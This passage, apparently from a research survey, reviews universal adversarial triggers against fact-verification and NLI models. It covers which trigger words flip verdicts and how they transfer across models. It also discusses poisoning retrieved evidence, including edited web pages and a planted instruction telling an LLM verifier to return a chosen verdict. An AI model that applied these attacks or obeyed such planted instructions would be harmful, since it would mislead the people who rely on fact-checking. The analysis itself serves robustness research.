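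Wallace and colleagues found the same gap in reading comprehension. "Because" has the highest PMI of the words that come before answers to "why" questions, and it appears in their trigger. But when they built 20 triggers for each question type from high-PMI words, even the best were only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. For sentiment, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* uses word frequency, a cruder measure than PMI, and reports that adding three of the most frequent words in negative reviews reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 38 percent, while the gradient search reduced it to 8.6 percent.

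*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a study of automated essay scoring, reports that the most harmful triggers had the lowest PMI with the scores they affected most. This seems to contradict the account, but the listed PMI values are all positive, so even these words occur with those scores more often than chance would predict.

FEVER is closer to SNLI than to any of these tasks. Both have short, crowd-written sentences that annotators altered to fit a label, which is how strong single-word cues arise. Cues are probably weaker in essays or contracts, whose writers had no label in mind.

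### Why it is hard to push verdicts towards support

Triggers rarely turn contradiction into entailment in SNLI or REFUTES into SUPPORTS in FEVER. Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap is the reason, since NLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A trigger is the same for every input, so it can't repeat the words of each premise, and if anything it lowers the overlap.

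They didn't test this idea. It fits FEVER reasonably well, since many supported claims closely follow a sentence in Wikipedia. The only words that a fixed trigger could share with nearly all evidence are very common ones, such as "of" and "is". Atanasova and colleagues' second search found such words for NEI → SUPPORTS. These words had almost no effect, but the model may give them little weight. A better test would add a word from its own evidence to each claim and check whether SUPPORTS becomes more likely.

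Another explanation, from Verma and Agarwal, is that contradiction examples already contain so many words predictive of their label that adding one word predictive of another class can't outweigh them. They count 312 occurrences of the five words most strongly correlated with contradiction, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

These numbers are too small to support the argument. Verma and Agarwal don't state how many examples they counted. Even if they counted only SNLI's validation data, which has roughly 3,000 examples per class, 312 occurrences could protect at most about a tenth of the contradictions, yet the model still labelled 84 percent of them correctly. A longer list of words would cover more, but even Schuster and colleagues' 1,000 phrases give away only about a third of the refuted claims in FEVER. If the argument were right, the other two thirds should be easy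 to flip, but the FEVER triggers flipped far fewer. A proper test would split refuted claims into those with and without a giveaway phrase and compare how often each group flips.

A simpler explanation is that support has no strong cues. Singla and colleagues took words from the sequences they had generated for one class and put them in front of real examples of another. Contradiction words such as "nap" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91 percent to between 2 and 9 percent. Entailment words never cut accuracy below 68 percent on neutral examples or 70 percent on contradiction examples. (They describe the first result the other way round, as entailment words lowering accuracy on contradiction examples, but 91 percent is the model's accuracy on entailment, and their table gives accuracy for the class that received the words.) Similarly, in FEVER, "yet to" predicts REFUTES far more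 strongly than "least one" predicts SUPPORTS.

Even a perfect verifier would show part of the asymmetry. A supported claim has to agree with the evidence in every detail, so one extra word can make it unsupported. A refuted claim conflicts with the evidence somewhere, and adding a word at the front usually doesn't remove the conflict. Words that weaken the claim are exceptions, which may be why "some" was the best trigger for REFUTES → SUPPORTS.

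### The geometric account

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that a trigger works because of where it lies in the model's internal space. They studied the trigger that makes GPT-2 produce racist text. For each sentence in ten groups, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over its words to get one vector of 768 numbers, then reduced these vectors to fewer dimensions with UMAP and measured distances. The trigger, which reads as gibberish, was close to the racist sentences used to find it and to other racist text, and further from harmless sentences. They suggest that the model processes the trigger as if it were meaningful racist text.

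When they repeated this with triggers for flat-earth and anti-vaccination text, the triggers were close to sentences promoting each view and also to sentences opposing it. So the region seems to capture the topic but not the position, which is a serious limit for fact verification, where claims on the same topic can have opposite verdicts.

Subhash and colleagues tested only text generation and left classification for later work. They warn that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture. The finding is less surprising than it sounds, because the search selected a trigger that made that kind of text likely.

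For a verifier, I would treat the geometric account as a complement to word statistics. Refuted claims have no common topic, so if they occupy their own region, they probably share phrasing. Geometry could then explain how a cue spreads to rare words. A pretrained model places "nobody" near other negations, so a verifier that learned to link "did not" with REFUTES might respond the same way to "nobody", even if that word was rare in its training claims.

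### The missing count for FEVER's triggers

Atanasova and colleagues don't report PMI or LMI for any of their triggers, and there seems to be no published study that does, but the list of triggers can still be compared with the lists of top phrases. The trigger "only" is half of the phrase "only ever", and "didn" is a fragment of "didn't", the contraction of "did not". But "nothing", "nobody" and "neither" aren't among the ten top phrases for REFUTES, which are word pairs, so the triggers match the phrases more in meaning than in wording. Triggers like "investors" and "recommended" don't resemble any of the phrases.

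These words would be easy to count, since the FEVER claims are public. If "nothing" and "nobody" were rare in the training data, or no more common in refuted claims than in others, that would be evidence against the simple version of the account and would favor the geometric version.

Even a perfect match between triggers and high-PMI words would leave the cause uncertain. Negations are common in refuted claims and also reverse a sentence's meaning, so we can't tell from a high PMI whether the verifier responds to the correlation or the meaning. A high rank also explains little if hundreds of other words rank as high and don't change the verdict when added to a claim. Settling the question requires removing the correlation between "nothing" and REFUTES from the training data, retraining the verifier and checking whether the word still flips verdicts. Schuster and colleagues trained verifiers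 on claims reweighted so that "did not" no longer predicted REFUTES, but they tested them on the symmetric pairs and not on triggers.

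## Transfer experiments across models and datasets

A trigger can generalise to new inputs, to other models trained on the same data, and to other datasets or tasks. Wallace and colleagues' definition of "universal" covers only new inputs, since it requires a trigger to produce the target prediction on any input from a dataset. They report the effect on other models as a separate finding. Their models for each task shared a training set, and they left the search for triggers that work across datasets or tasks to future work. People also use "universal" to mean that a trigger works on any model, but Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers optimised on chat models transferred inconsistently.

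Triggers generalise easily to new inputs. Song and colleagues searched for triggers on development data and then tested them on test data. With their own method, accuracy under attack differed between the two sets by at most 2.5 percentage points on sentiment analysis and one point on NLI. This makes the possible reuse of validation claims in the FEVER study less worrying.

Transfer to other models matters more to an attacker who can't see the target's parameters.

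### Three models trained on SNLI

The most detailed transfer results come from SNLI, where Wallace and colleagues used three models. ESIM processes each sentence with a recurrent network, so it takes word order into account. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words in the hypothesis with words in the premise and largely ignores their order. Both use GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. DA-ELMo has the DA architecture but gets its vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model that builds each word's vector from its characters and the surrounding sentence.

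The researchers averaged gradients from ESIM and DA to find the triggers and kept DA-ELMo out of the search. They then put each word in front of the hypotheses in the test set. The table gives the accuracy of each model, in percent, on examples with the stated correct label:

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none added | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
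| | "nobody" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | "never" | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| | "sad" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | "scared" | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| | "championship" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | none added | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| | "nobody" | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| | "sleeps" | 4.6 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| | "nothing" | 1.7 | 23.6 | 14.6 |
| | "none" | 6.0 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| | "sleeping" | 6.1 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Contradiction | none added | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
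| | "joyously" | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |
| | "anticipating" | 79.9 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| | "talented" | 79.8 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| | "impress" | 80.4 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
| | "inspiring" | 78.0 | 65.8 | 70.6 |

The entailment triggers transferred almost perfectly. "Nobody" cut accuracy from about 90 percent to 0.5 percent or less on all three models, and each of the other four words cut it to about 1.5 percent or less. Triggers were much less effective on contradiction examples, where accuracy fell by an average of 8 points on ESIM, 18 on DA and 19 on DA-ELMo. Those averages come from the five words found for that class, such as "joyously", so they don't measure the effect of "nobody" on contradiction examples.

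Wallace and colleagues write that DA-ELMo's accuracy fell the most even though they never targeted it. This is true for entailment and contradiction but not for neutral, where ESIM lost 81 points and DA-ELMo lost 64. On entailment, DA-ELMo lost more than the others only because it started higher, since all three models ended with an average accuracy below 1 percent.

DA-ELMo also had the same training data as both models used in the search and the same architecture as one of them, so the experiment mainly tests whether a trigger still works with different word vectors. It does, and that isn't trivial, because the gradients came from GloVe's embedding space, which is unrelated to ELMo's.

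The table also doesn't show which wrong label DA-ELMo predicted. The researchers give a full breakdown of labels only for DA. "Nobody" and "never" made DA label nearly all the entailment examples as contradictions, while "sad", "scared" and "championship" made it label at least 94 percent of them as neutral. An attacker who wants a particular label from another model would need the same breakdown for that model.

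Transfer was less complete in reading comprehension, where the trigger goes into the passage and has to make the model select a false answer. Averaged over four question types, triggers from a search on one model succeeded 43 percent of the time on that model and 18 percent on three others. Inserting the false answer without trigger words succeeded 15 and 8 percent of the time, so the trigger words added about 28 points on the original model and 10 on the others. When the search used two copies of the model, the added effect fell to 22 points on the original model and rose to 15 on the others.

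### From ESIM to ELECTRA

Verma and Agarwal tested transfer between less similar models, which share neither an architecture nor an embedding space. They searched for triggers on ESIM with GloVe vectors, then applied them to ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on SNLI. ELECTRA-small's accuracy on entailment was 26 percent with the triggers, compared with 71 percent with random words.

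The triggers transferred substantially, but ELECTRA still classified about a quarter of the entailment examples correctly, whereas Wallace and colleagues' models got almost none right. Pretraining may have made ELECTRA more resistant. The trigger sets differed, though, so weaker trigger words could explain some of the gap.

A trigger found on one model has transferred to another only if it does more damage there than a random word does. On ELECTRA, the triggers did 45 points more damage than random words, a far larger difference than chance could produce with about 1,000 test examples.

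The labels that ELECTRA chose for entailment examples make the difference clearer:

| Added to the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.23% | 7.65% | 2.11% |
| Random words | 71.20% | 21.85% | 6.95% |
| Triggers | 25.78% | 32.93% | 41.29% |

Random words mostly moved examples to neutral, which is sometimes a reasonable answer. If the premise describes a woman buying food, adding "diners" to the start of the hypothesis may introduce something the premise doesn't mention. The triggers also moved examples to neutral, but they raised the share of contradictions from 2 to 41 percent, while random words raised it only to 7 percent.

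A random-word baseline can't control for negation. If a word such as "nobody" reverses the meaning of a sentence, it should "transfer" to every competent model, even if the models share no flaw. Transfer of words like "championship" is better evidence of a shared weakness, though these words may also add information that the premise doesn't support.

Some studies use a much stronger random baseline. Song and colleagues tried 256 random word sequences on ESIM and kept the one that left the lowest accuracy. These are the results for three-word sequences, next to those of the Wallace method:

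| Task and correct label | No trigger | Best of 256 random sequences | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76% | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52% | 17.43% | 0.06% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83% | 61.48% | 47.20% |
| Sentiment, positive | 89.00% | 49.17% | 18.92% |
| Sentiment, negative | 82.57% | 32.79% | 9.10% |

The sentiment results come from a different model, described below. The words in the first row did more damage than Verma and Agarwal's random words, which left 71 percent accuracy on entailment, because they were selected for it. A typical random word lowers accuracy modestly, but words that lower it drastically are common enough that 256 tries will find some.

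The performance of random search also depends on which words it may use. Song and colleagues banned sentiment words, and gradient search then clearly outperformed random search on movie reviews. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* allowed sentiment words, and its random search found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3 percent, close to the 8.6 percent from gradient search.

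Choosing the best of 256 sequences requires only the target model's predictions, so an attacker who can send it enough queries can search on it directly instead of relying on transfer. Transfer matters most when queries are expensive, limited or likely to attract attention.

### Transfer in sentiment analysis

Song and colleagues tested transfer between architectures and between datasets, using the natural-looking phrases from their text generator. Their first model was an LSTM, a recurrent network, trained on sentences from movie reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For the architecture test they also trained BERT on SST. For the dataset test they trained a second LSTM on IMDB, a collection of full-length movie reviews. They report drops in accuracy, and subtracting these from the starting figures gives the following percentages:

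| Searched on → tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → BERT (both SST) | 93 → 79 | 91 → 40 |
| BERT → LSTM (both SST) | 89 → 48 | 83 → 57 |
| SST → IMDB (both LSTM) | 90 → 61 | 90 → 72 |
| IMDB → SST (both LSTM) | 89 → 55 | 83 → 53 |

Every trigger kept some effect, but the amount varied widely. On the original LSTM, the triggers had caused drops of 46 to 63 points on positive reviews and 63 to 74 on negative ones, depending on length. The drops on BERT were therefore less than a third as large on positive reviews and at least two thirds as large on negative ones.

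Song and colleagues didn't test random phrases on BERT, which makes the smaller drops hard to interpret. On the original LSTM, the best of 256 unoptimised phrases from their generator caused a drop of at least 34 points on positive reviews. The 14-point drop on BERT could therefore be little more than the effect of putting an irrelevant phrase in front of a review. The 51-point drop on negative reviews is much harder to explain that way.

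The results of the dataset test are encouraging for an attacker, but the two datasets are similar. SST and IMDB both contain English movie reviews with the same two labels. Triggers did less damage going from SST to IMDB than in the other direction, which may be because IMDB reviews are much longer, so a short trigger makes up a smaller part of the text.

Singla and colleagues used no real data to search for triggers on an LSTM with fixed word vectors. They then tested the triggers on an LSTM with ELMo vectors. "Useless endurance useless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent on the original model and from 86.2 to 32 percent on the ELMo model. "Compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3 to 8.1 percent on the original model and from 86.9 to 35 percent on the ELMo model. The first result is weaker than it looks because "useless" is plainly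 a negative word, although the researchers say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. A model has some reason to call a review negative if it begins with that word.

### LinkPrompt on larger language models

Xu and Wang searched for LinkPrompt triggers on RoBERTa-large, then tested them on BERT-large, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo. None of their six text classification tasks involves checking a claim against evidence. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

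On BERT-large, five-token LinkPrompt triggers succeeded 37 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the task and the weight given to natural wording. They were less effective than on RoBERTa-large, where the best setting for each task exceeded 70 percent, but they still worked. Even a rate near 50 percent can mean severe damage. Five of the tasks have only two labels, and on these a trigger that makes the model give every text the same label turns about half of its correct predictions into errors.

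Xu and Wang conclude that LinkPrompt transfers better than the same search without the naturalness term on most datasets, especially with longer triggers. With three-token triggers, the plain search transferred better on five of the six tasks at every weight they tried for the naturalness term. With five or seven tokens, LinkPrompt transferred better on each task at one or more of the weights. Part of this advantage may come from picking the best weight after seeing the results.

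For Llama 2, Xu and Wang first fine-tuned the model on each task. They report that the triggers did significantly better than random token combinations, which is the most useful of their transfer results because it includes that comparison. For GPT-3.5-turbo they give no random baseline:

| Task | Accuracy without trigger | Success rate of five-token triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 92.48% | 23.82% |
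| Sentiment, IMDB | 86.80% | 51.04% |
| Hate speech | 68.60% | 39.94% |
| News topic | 68.10% | 62.05% |
| Fake reviews | 58.03% | 39.85% |
| Fake news | 54.87% | 64.23% |

The fake-news figure may be a poor measure of the triggers' effect, even though it seems the most relevant to fact-checking. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 55 percent of the time on a task with two labels, so it was close to guessing. If a model guesses again after any small change to the text, about half of its previously correct answers will become wrong. The SST-2 result is easier to trust because the model could do that task, and the triggers changed fewer than a quarter of its correct answers.

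The scoring rule may also overstate the attack's success, because an answer counted as correct only if the right label appeared among the first five tokens of the model's output. A string like "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" just before the answer might make a chat model reply in an unexpected format, which would count as a successful attack even if the model had judged the text correctly.

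The results for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both from 2023, show that triggers from a much smaller model could affect the large models of that time. Current models are several generations newer and may respond differently.

### Why shared training data predicts transfer

Models trained on the same examples are exposed to the same correlations between words and labels. Corpus statistics for SNLI show that "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, so any model that learns this correlation becomes vulnerable to the word, whatever its architecture.

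This account also predicts that contradiction examples should be hard to attack, because strong single-word cues for entailment are rarer in SNLI than those for contradiction. Contradiction examples were the hardest to attack on all four models, including ELECTRA, where they lost only 7 points. Resistance and vulnerability both carried over between models, which suggests that they come largely from the data.

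Triggers can also transfer between text generation models. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 model produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58 of 100 samples from a model about three times as large, which OpenAI had trained on the same web text.

Shared data can't fully explain these results, though. ESIM and DA-ELMo had the same training examples, yet "sleeping" reduced accuracy on neutral examples to 6 percent for ESIM and 29 percent for DA-ELMo. Song and colleagues' LSTM and BERT models also shared their data, but on positive reviews, transferred triggers lowered accuracy by 14 points in one direction and 41 in the other. The models must differ in how heavily they rely on particular words, or the search must have exploited quirks of one model.

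There is direct evidence of such quirks in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from their triggers one at a time. On the original model this always made the attack weaker, but on an ELMo-based model some removals made it stronger. Shortening the trigger for "why" questions raised its success rate there from 49.7 to 72.9 percent. Some of the removed tokens had evidently helped only against the model used in the search. (The researchers had to query the ELMo model to discover which tokens to remove, so the higher figure isn't pure transfer.)

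LinkPrompt is an even clearer exception. Xu and Wang searched for triggers on a general RoBERTa model using Wikipedia text, without any data from the six tasks, so the search couldn't exploit giveaway words in the fine-tuning data. The triggers still worked on models fine-tuned for those tasks, probably because of a weakness from their shared pretraining. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a trigger that works across tasks.

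### What this implies for FEVER

Atanasova and colleagues report results only for the RoBERTa verifier they attacked. No published study appears to have taken triggers found on one fact verification model and tested them on another.

Their list of trigger words does contain some accidental evidence of transfer from NLI. "Nobody", "never", "nothing" and "none" appear both in the SNLI table above and among the strongest words against supported claims in FEVER. They cut the verifier's F1 on those claims from 0.938 to between 0.017 and 0.071. An attacker could have copied these words from Wallace and colleagues' paper, published a year earlier, and done about as much damage as with a new search on FEVER.

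But all four are negations, the words most likely to change the correct verdict. The other five words in the entailment and neutral rows of the SNLI table ("sad", "scared", "championship", "sleeps" and "sleeping") aren't among the published FEVER triggers. They may still work on FEVER, since Atanasova and colleagues list only the top three words for each direction. It wouldn't be surprising if they failed, though, because "sleeping" is a natural way to contradict a photo caption about people doing something, whereas FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia.

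The student experiment on DistilBERT is the closest thing to a test on a second verifier. Its search found a trigger containing "nothing", which was also one of the strongest words against RoBERTa. This overlap suggests that the word would transfer, but the DistilBERT trigger also contained "segments", and the student never tried the original list.

The NLI results suggest that "nothing" would also reduce the accuracy of other verifiers trained on FEVER, and that refuted claims would again be harder to attack. FEVER shares the features that favoured transfer in SNLI, because its verifiers learn from the same claims and those claims contain strong cues for REFUTES. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, since even within SNLI, average accuracy on entailment under attack ranged from under 1 percent on the older models to 26 percent on ELECTRA.

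Triggers seem less likely to transfer to a verifier trained on claims from another source. FEVER's annotators often made claims false by negating them, but politicians and social media users don't tend to do this. A verifier trained on their claims might not associate "nothing" with REFUTES. If adding the word still changed its prediction to REFUTES, one would have to check whether the verifier had processed the negation correctly.

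Testing transfer between FEVER verifiers would take little work, because the trigger words and the claims are public. One would add each trigger word, and an equal number of random words, to the same claims and record all three verdicts from several verifiers. Words such as "investors" would be the most informative, since they are unlikely to reverse a claim's meaning and had a moderate effect on RoBERTa. If they affected other verifiers no more than random words did, their effect on RoBERTa was probably specific to that model.

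## Triggers in the evidence and tests on language-model verifiers

In the FEVER experiments described so far, the trigger went into the claim. An attacker could instead put it in the evidence, for instance by editing a web page that a fact-checking system searches. No published study appears to have looked for a universal trigger that works in the evidence given to a fact verification model. The closest experiment comes from question answering.

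### What changes when the trigger moves to the evidence

The search for a trigger would hardly change, since the attacker would minimise the same average loss with the trigger added to the evidence instead of the claim. In a laboratory test, the researcher gives the altered evidence directly to the verifier, but a working system first has to retrieve it. The attack then succeeds on a share *r* × *s* of all claims, where *r* is the share for which the system retrieves the altered passage and *s* is the share of those whose verdict changes. If the system retrieves the passage for 2 percent of claims and half of their verdicts change, the attack succeeds on 1 percent of all claims. For a trigger in the claim, *r* is 1, because the verifier always receives the claim.

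A fixed phrase can do little to raise *r*, because retrieval systems look for passages that resemble the claim, and no phrase resembles every claim. The attacker would therefore have to insert the trigger into pages that systems already retrieve. One edit to an article about Cyprus could then affect every claim about Cyprus, whoever wrote it, whereas putting the trigger in the claim requires control over the wording of each one.

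The trigger would also have to outweigh more text. One word makes up about a tenth of a typical FEVER claim, but only 1/500 of the evidence if the verifier reads five passages of 100 words each. The other four passages may contain a sentence that is enough to support or refute the claim.

Giveaway phrases arose in FEVER's claims because annotators wrote them with a verdict in mind. The annotators took the evidence from Wikipedia, whose authors weren't writing to support or refute a claim, which is another reason to expect weak triggers in FEVER's evidence. NEI claims could be an exception, because a retrieval system supplied their evidence and may have selected different kinds of text than the annotators did.

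Adding a trigger to the evidence also makes it harder to judge whether the original label still holds, because changing the meaning of the evidence can change the correct verdict. The trigger exposes a fault in the model only if a reader would still draw the same conclusion from the altered passage.

### Triggers in SQuAD passages

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which a model answers by selecting a stretch of the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger at the start of each paragraph to make the model select a false answer inside the trigger. They fixed one false answer for each type of question, such as "donald trump" for "who" and "new york" for "where", and searched for words to put around it.

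The search used BiDAF, a reading model with fixed GloVe word vectors. The researchers then tried the triggers on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo vectors and one that reads words character by character. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate in percent when they inserted the false answer alone, and the second is the rate with the full trigger:

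| Question | Number | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo variant | Character variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 → 31.6 | 3.2 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 → 48.3 | 14.5 → 21.9 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 → 44.0 | 19.2 → 20.8 | 26.5 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 → 46.7 | 5.4 → 9.4 | 0.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 9.4 |

The triggers worked on all three unseen models, but "why" questions inflate the average gain of 10 points mentioned earlier. Weighting every question equally lowers it to about 7 points, because only 155 of the 2,455 questions ask "why". The paper's headline figure of 72 percent for "why" questions appears to be the rate for the shortened trigger on the ELMo variant.

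Word associations only partly explain why the triggers work, since triggers built from those associations were weak. For example, "how" never appears within four words of the answer to a "who" question, yet both "who" triggers contain it.

Word order also matters, which associations between single words can't explain. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words surrounding the false answer, the average success rate on BiDAF fell from 31.6 to 1.7 percent for "why" questions and from 42.9 to 34.8 percent for "where" questions.

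Cutting each question down to its question word gave a better explanation. When the entire question was "who?", "when?" or "where?", BiDAF chose the false answer every time, and with "why?" it did so 96 percent of the time. The model seems to select text that fits the type of question, and the other words in the question normally lead it to the right place. This also explains why the triggers still worked when the answer was changed. With "jeff dean" in place of "donald trump", the success rate was 40.8 percent.

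A trigger's position would matter to anyone attacking a fact-checking system, because the attacker can't choose where a passage will appear when the system joins several together. Moving one "who" trigger from the start of the paragraph to the end cut its success rate from 34.4 to 13.5 percent, while the "why" trigger's rate rose slightly.

None of these rates can serve as an estimate for fact verification. The SQuAD trigger contains the answer that the attacker wants, and the model only has to copy it, whereas a verifier chooses among three labels. The triggers also exploit the fact that a question indicates what kind of answer it needs, a signal that claims lack. A SQuAD model must always select an answer, so it can't label the evidence insufficient when the text is confusing, as a verifier can. The researchers also put the trigger into every paragraph themselves, which amounts to setting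 *r* to 1.

### Evidence written for one claim

Researchers have often attacked the evidence that fact-checking systems use, but with text written for a particular claim. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 13 such attacks. In one, a fine-tuned GPT-2 writes false support for a claim, which misleads verifiers on both refuted and NEI claims. Another adds fabricated articles to the collection that the system searches. Accuracy falls as more articles are added, and NEI claims are especially vulnerable, presumably because no genuine evidence contradicts the fabrication.

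A more recent attack targets systems in which a large language model reads the retrieved passages. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted one to five passages per target claim and tested the attack on 11 language models, four retrievers and four datasets, including FEVER. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the verdict from supported to refuted or the reverse. The average success rate was 86 percent. When genuine evidence against the planted text was present, the rate was 80 percent on open-source models, 67 percent on reasoning models and 65 percent on commercial systems.

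Genuine passages competed with planted ones. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read ten passages about a FEVER claim, the attack succeeded 44 percent of the time with one planted passage and 63 percent with five.

These rates are high, but they are almost no evidence about universal triggers. Each passage gives the verifier a reason to change its verdict on one particular claim, so a text that disputes a claim about Cyprus is useless against one about Shakira. The attack does transfer well between models, since passages for a claim work on models that the attacker never used, but this is different from working on many claims.

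Wu and colleagues also tested a planted instruction to return a chosen verdict, which is slightly closer to a universal trigger. On FEVER, with ten passages, it succeeded 4 to 8 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 14 to 39 percent against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Because the instruction specifies a verdict, its low success rate against GPT-4o doesn't show that a trigger without any command would also fail.

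### A fixed phrase on language-model verifiers

Many recent verifiers are general language models prompted with the claim, the evidence and a request for a verdict. Some prompts contain only instructions (zero-shot), and others add a few solved examples (few-shot) or a request to think step by step.

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, tested three language-model verifiers and a fine-tuned BERT on FEVER. They altered the claims in 16 ways, left the evidence unchanged, and in one test added "and true is true" three times to the end of every claim. This seems to be the only published test of one fixed phrase across many claims on language-model verifiers. The phrase has an advantage over "nothing" or "only" because it is always true, so adding it doesn't change the correct verdict.

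The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column is for a test that shortens "did not" to "didn't" and makes similar contractions:

| Verifier | Original claims | Contractions | Added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 57.4 | 47.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot | 66.6 | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 72.7 | 70.3 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 83.8 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
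| Mistral 7B, step by step | 81.1 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 7B, zero-shot | 77.4 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 7B, few-shot | 61.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 7B, step by step | 72.1 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.0 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Contractions should leave most claims unchanged, yet BERT's score fell by almost 13 points. Something else must differ between the original and altered test sets, perhaps spacing or punctuation. The contractions column is therefore a fairer baseline than the original claims. The added phrase lowered scores by at most 4.4 points from that baseline in seven of the nine rows.

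Few-shot Llama lost 22 points, and few-shot Gemma did better with the phrase than with contractions. The Gemma row is hard to trust because the table lists a 7 percent success rate for contractions, while its accuracies imply 19 percent. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the phrase confuses Llama about the pattern in its solved examples. Because the phrase contains "true", it might also push the model towards SUPPORTS. Counting the wrong verdicts by label would show whether it does.

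Some other changes lowered scores far more. Replacing half the characters with lookalike digits and symbols, as in "M3xican", cut few-shot Mistral's score from 83.8 to 43.0 percent.

These models may still be vulnerable to universal triggers despite the small losses. The phrase "and true is true" didn't come from a search and has no target class, so a phrase chosen to cause errors could cause much larger losses. The added text is also twelve words long, and the experiment has no control that adds twelve other words, so even Llama's large loss may be due more to length than to wording.

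No published experiment appears to have tested an optimised trigger, or even the word "nothing", across many claims on a verifier built from a 2025 or 2026 model. The models in *FACTEVAL* date from 2023 and 2024. Cen and colleagues describe a shift in research from changing individual words to having language models rewrite whole claims. Fixed texts can still work on a recent model in other tasks. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report that one suffix per dataset flipped the decisions of a commercial decision model on 43 percent of unseen documents, but none of their datasets concerns fact verification.

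The 2020 results therefore can't serve as an estimate for present systems, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low. A model that works from instructions alone hasn't been trained on FEVER's labels, so it is less likely to associate "nothing" with REFUTES. But it may still answer REFUTES because it processes the word as a negation, which would be a valid reason. A large model fine-tuned on FEVER would learn from the same claims as RoBERTa did.

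### Rewritten claims

Leite and colleagues tested how verifiers cope with persuasive language. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote each claim with 15 techniques, such as appealing to popularity or making the wording vague. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to label claims true or false, without an NEI option. These are accuracies in percent on FEVER with the annotators' evidence:

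| Change to the claim | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonyms | 84.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Persuasive rewrite, random technique | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Persuasive rewrite, worst of 15 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

Much larger models gave no protection here. Llama and Mistral have more than 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, yet the three verifiers responded almost identically.

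The poor result in the last row mostly reflects the number of attempts. RoBERTa accepted false claims as true only 7 percent of the time when the technique was chosen at random. Rates for individual techniques ranged from 1 percent for several of them to 38 percent for vague wording. If the 15 attempts were independent, those rates imply that about 74 percent of false claims would get through at least once, close to the reported 75.9 percent. Unlike a universal attack, this one requires the attacker to query the verifier about every claim to find a version that works.

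The direction of the errors matches the trigger results. After a random rewrite, RoBERTa labelled 39 percent of true claims false, over five times the rate at which it labelled false claims true. Some of these errors may be reasonable. The researchers kept a technique if human checkers assigned the original label to more than 80 percent of its rewrites, and fewer than 1.5 percent of the rewrites reversed the label. Some of the rewrites that neither kept nor reversed the label had presumably become impossible to verify, and a verifier with only two labels cannot mark them as such.

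Without evidence, the same three models still labelled 81 to 84 percent of the original claims correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They presumably relied on giveaway phrases or memorised facts.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in claims and evidence, and accuracy fell by up to 62 percent, even for leading proprietary models. Some of the changes deliberately reversed the correct label, so the test partly measured whether a model notices a new number. Each change also had to fit its own claim, unlike a universal trigger.

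### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

A verifier that ignores the evidence has only the claim and its memory to go on. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, measured how often this happens. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences, and asked again, up to four times. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to NEI. The table shows the percentage of FEVER claims that still received their original correct label, calculated from the published scores:

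| Verifier | All evidence | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
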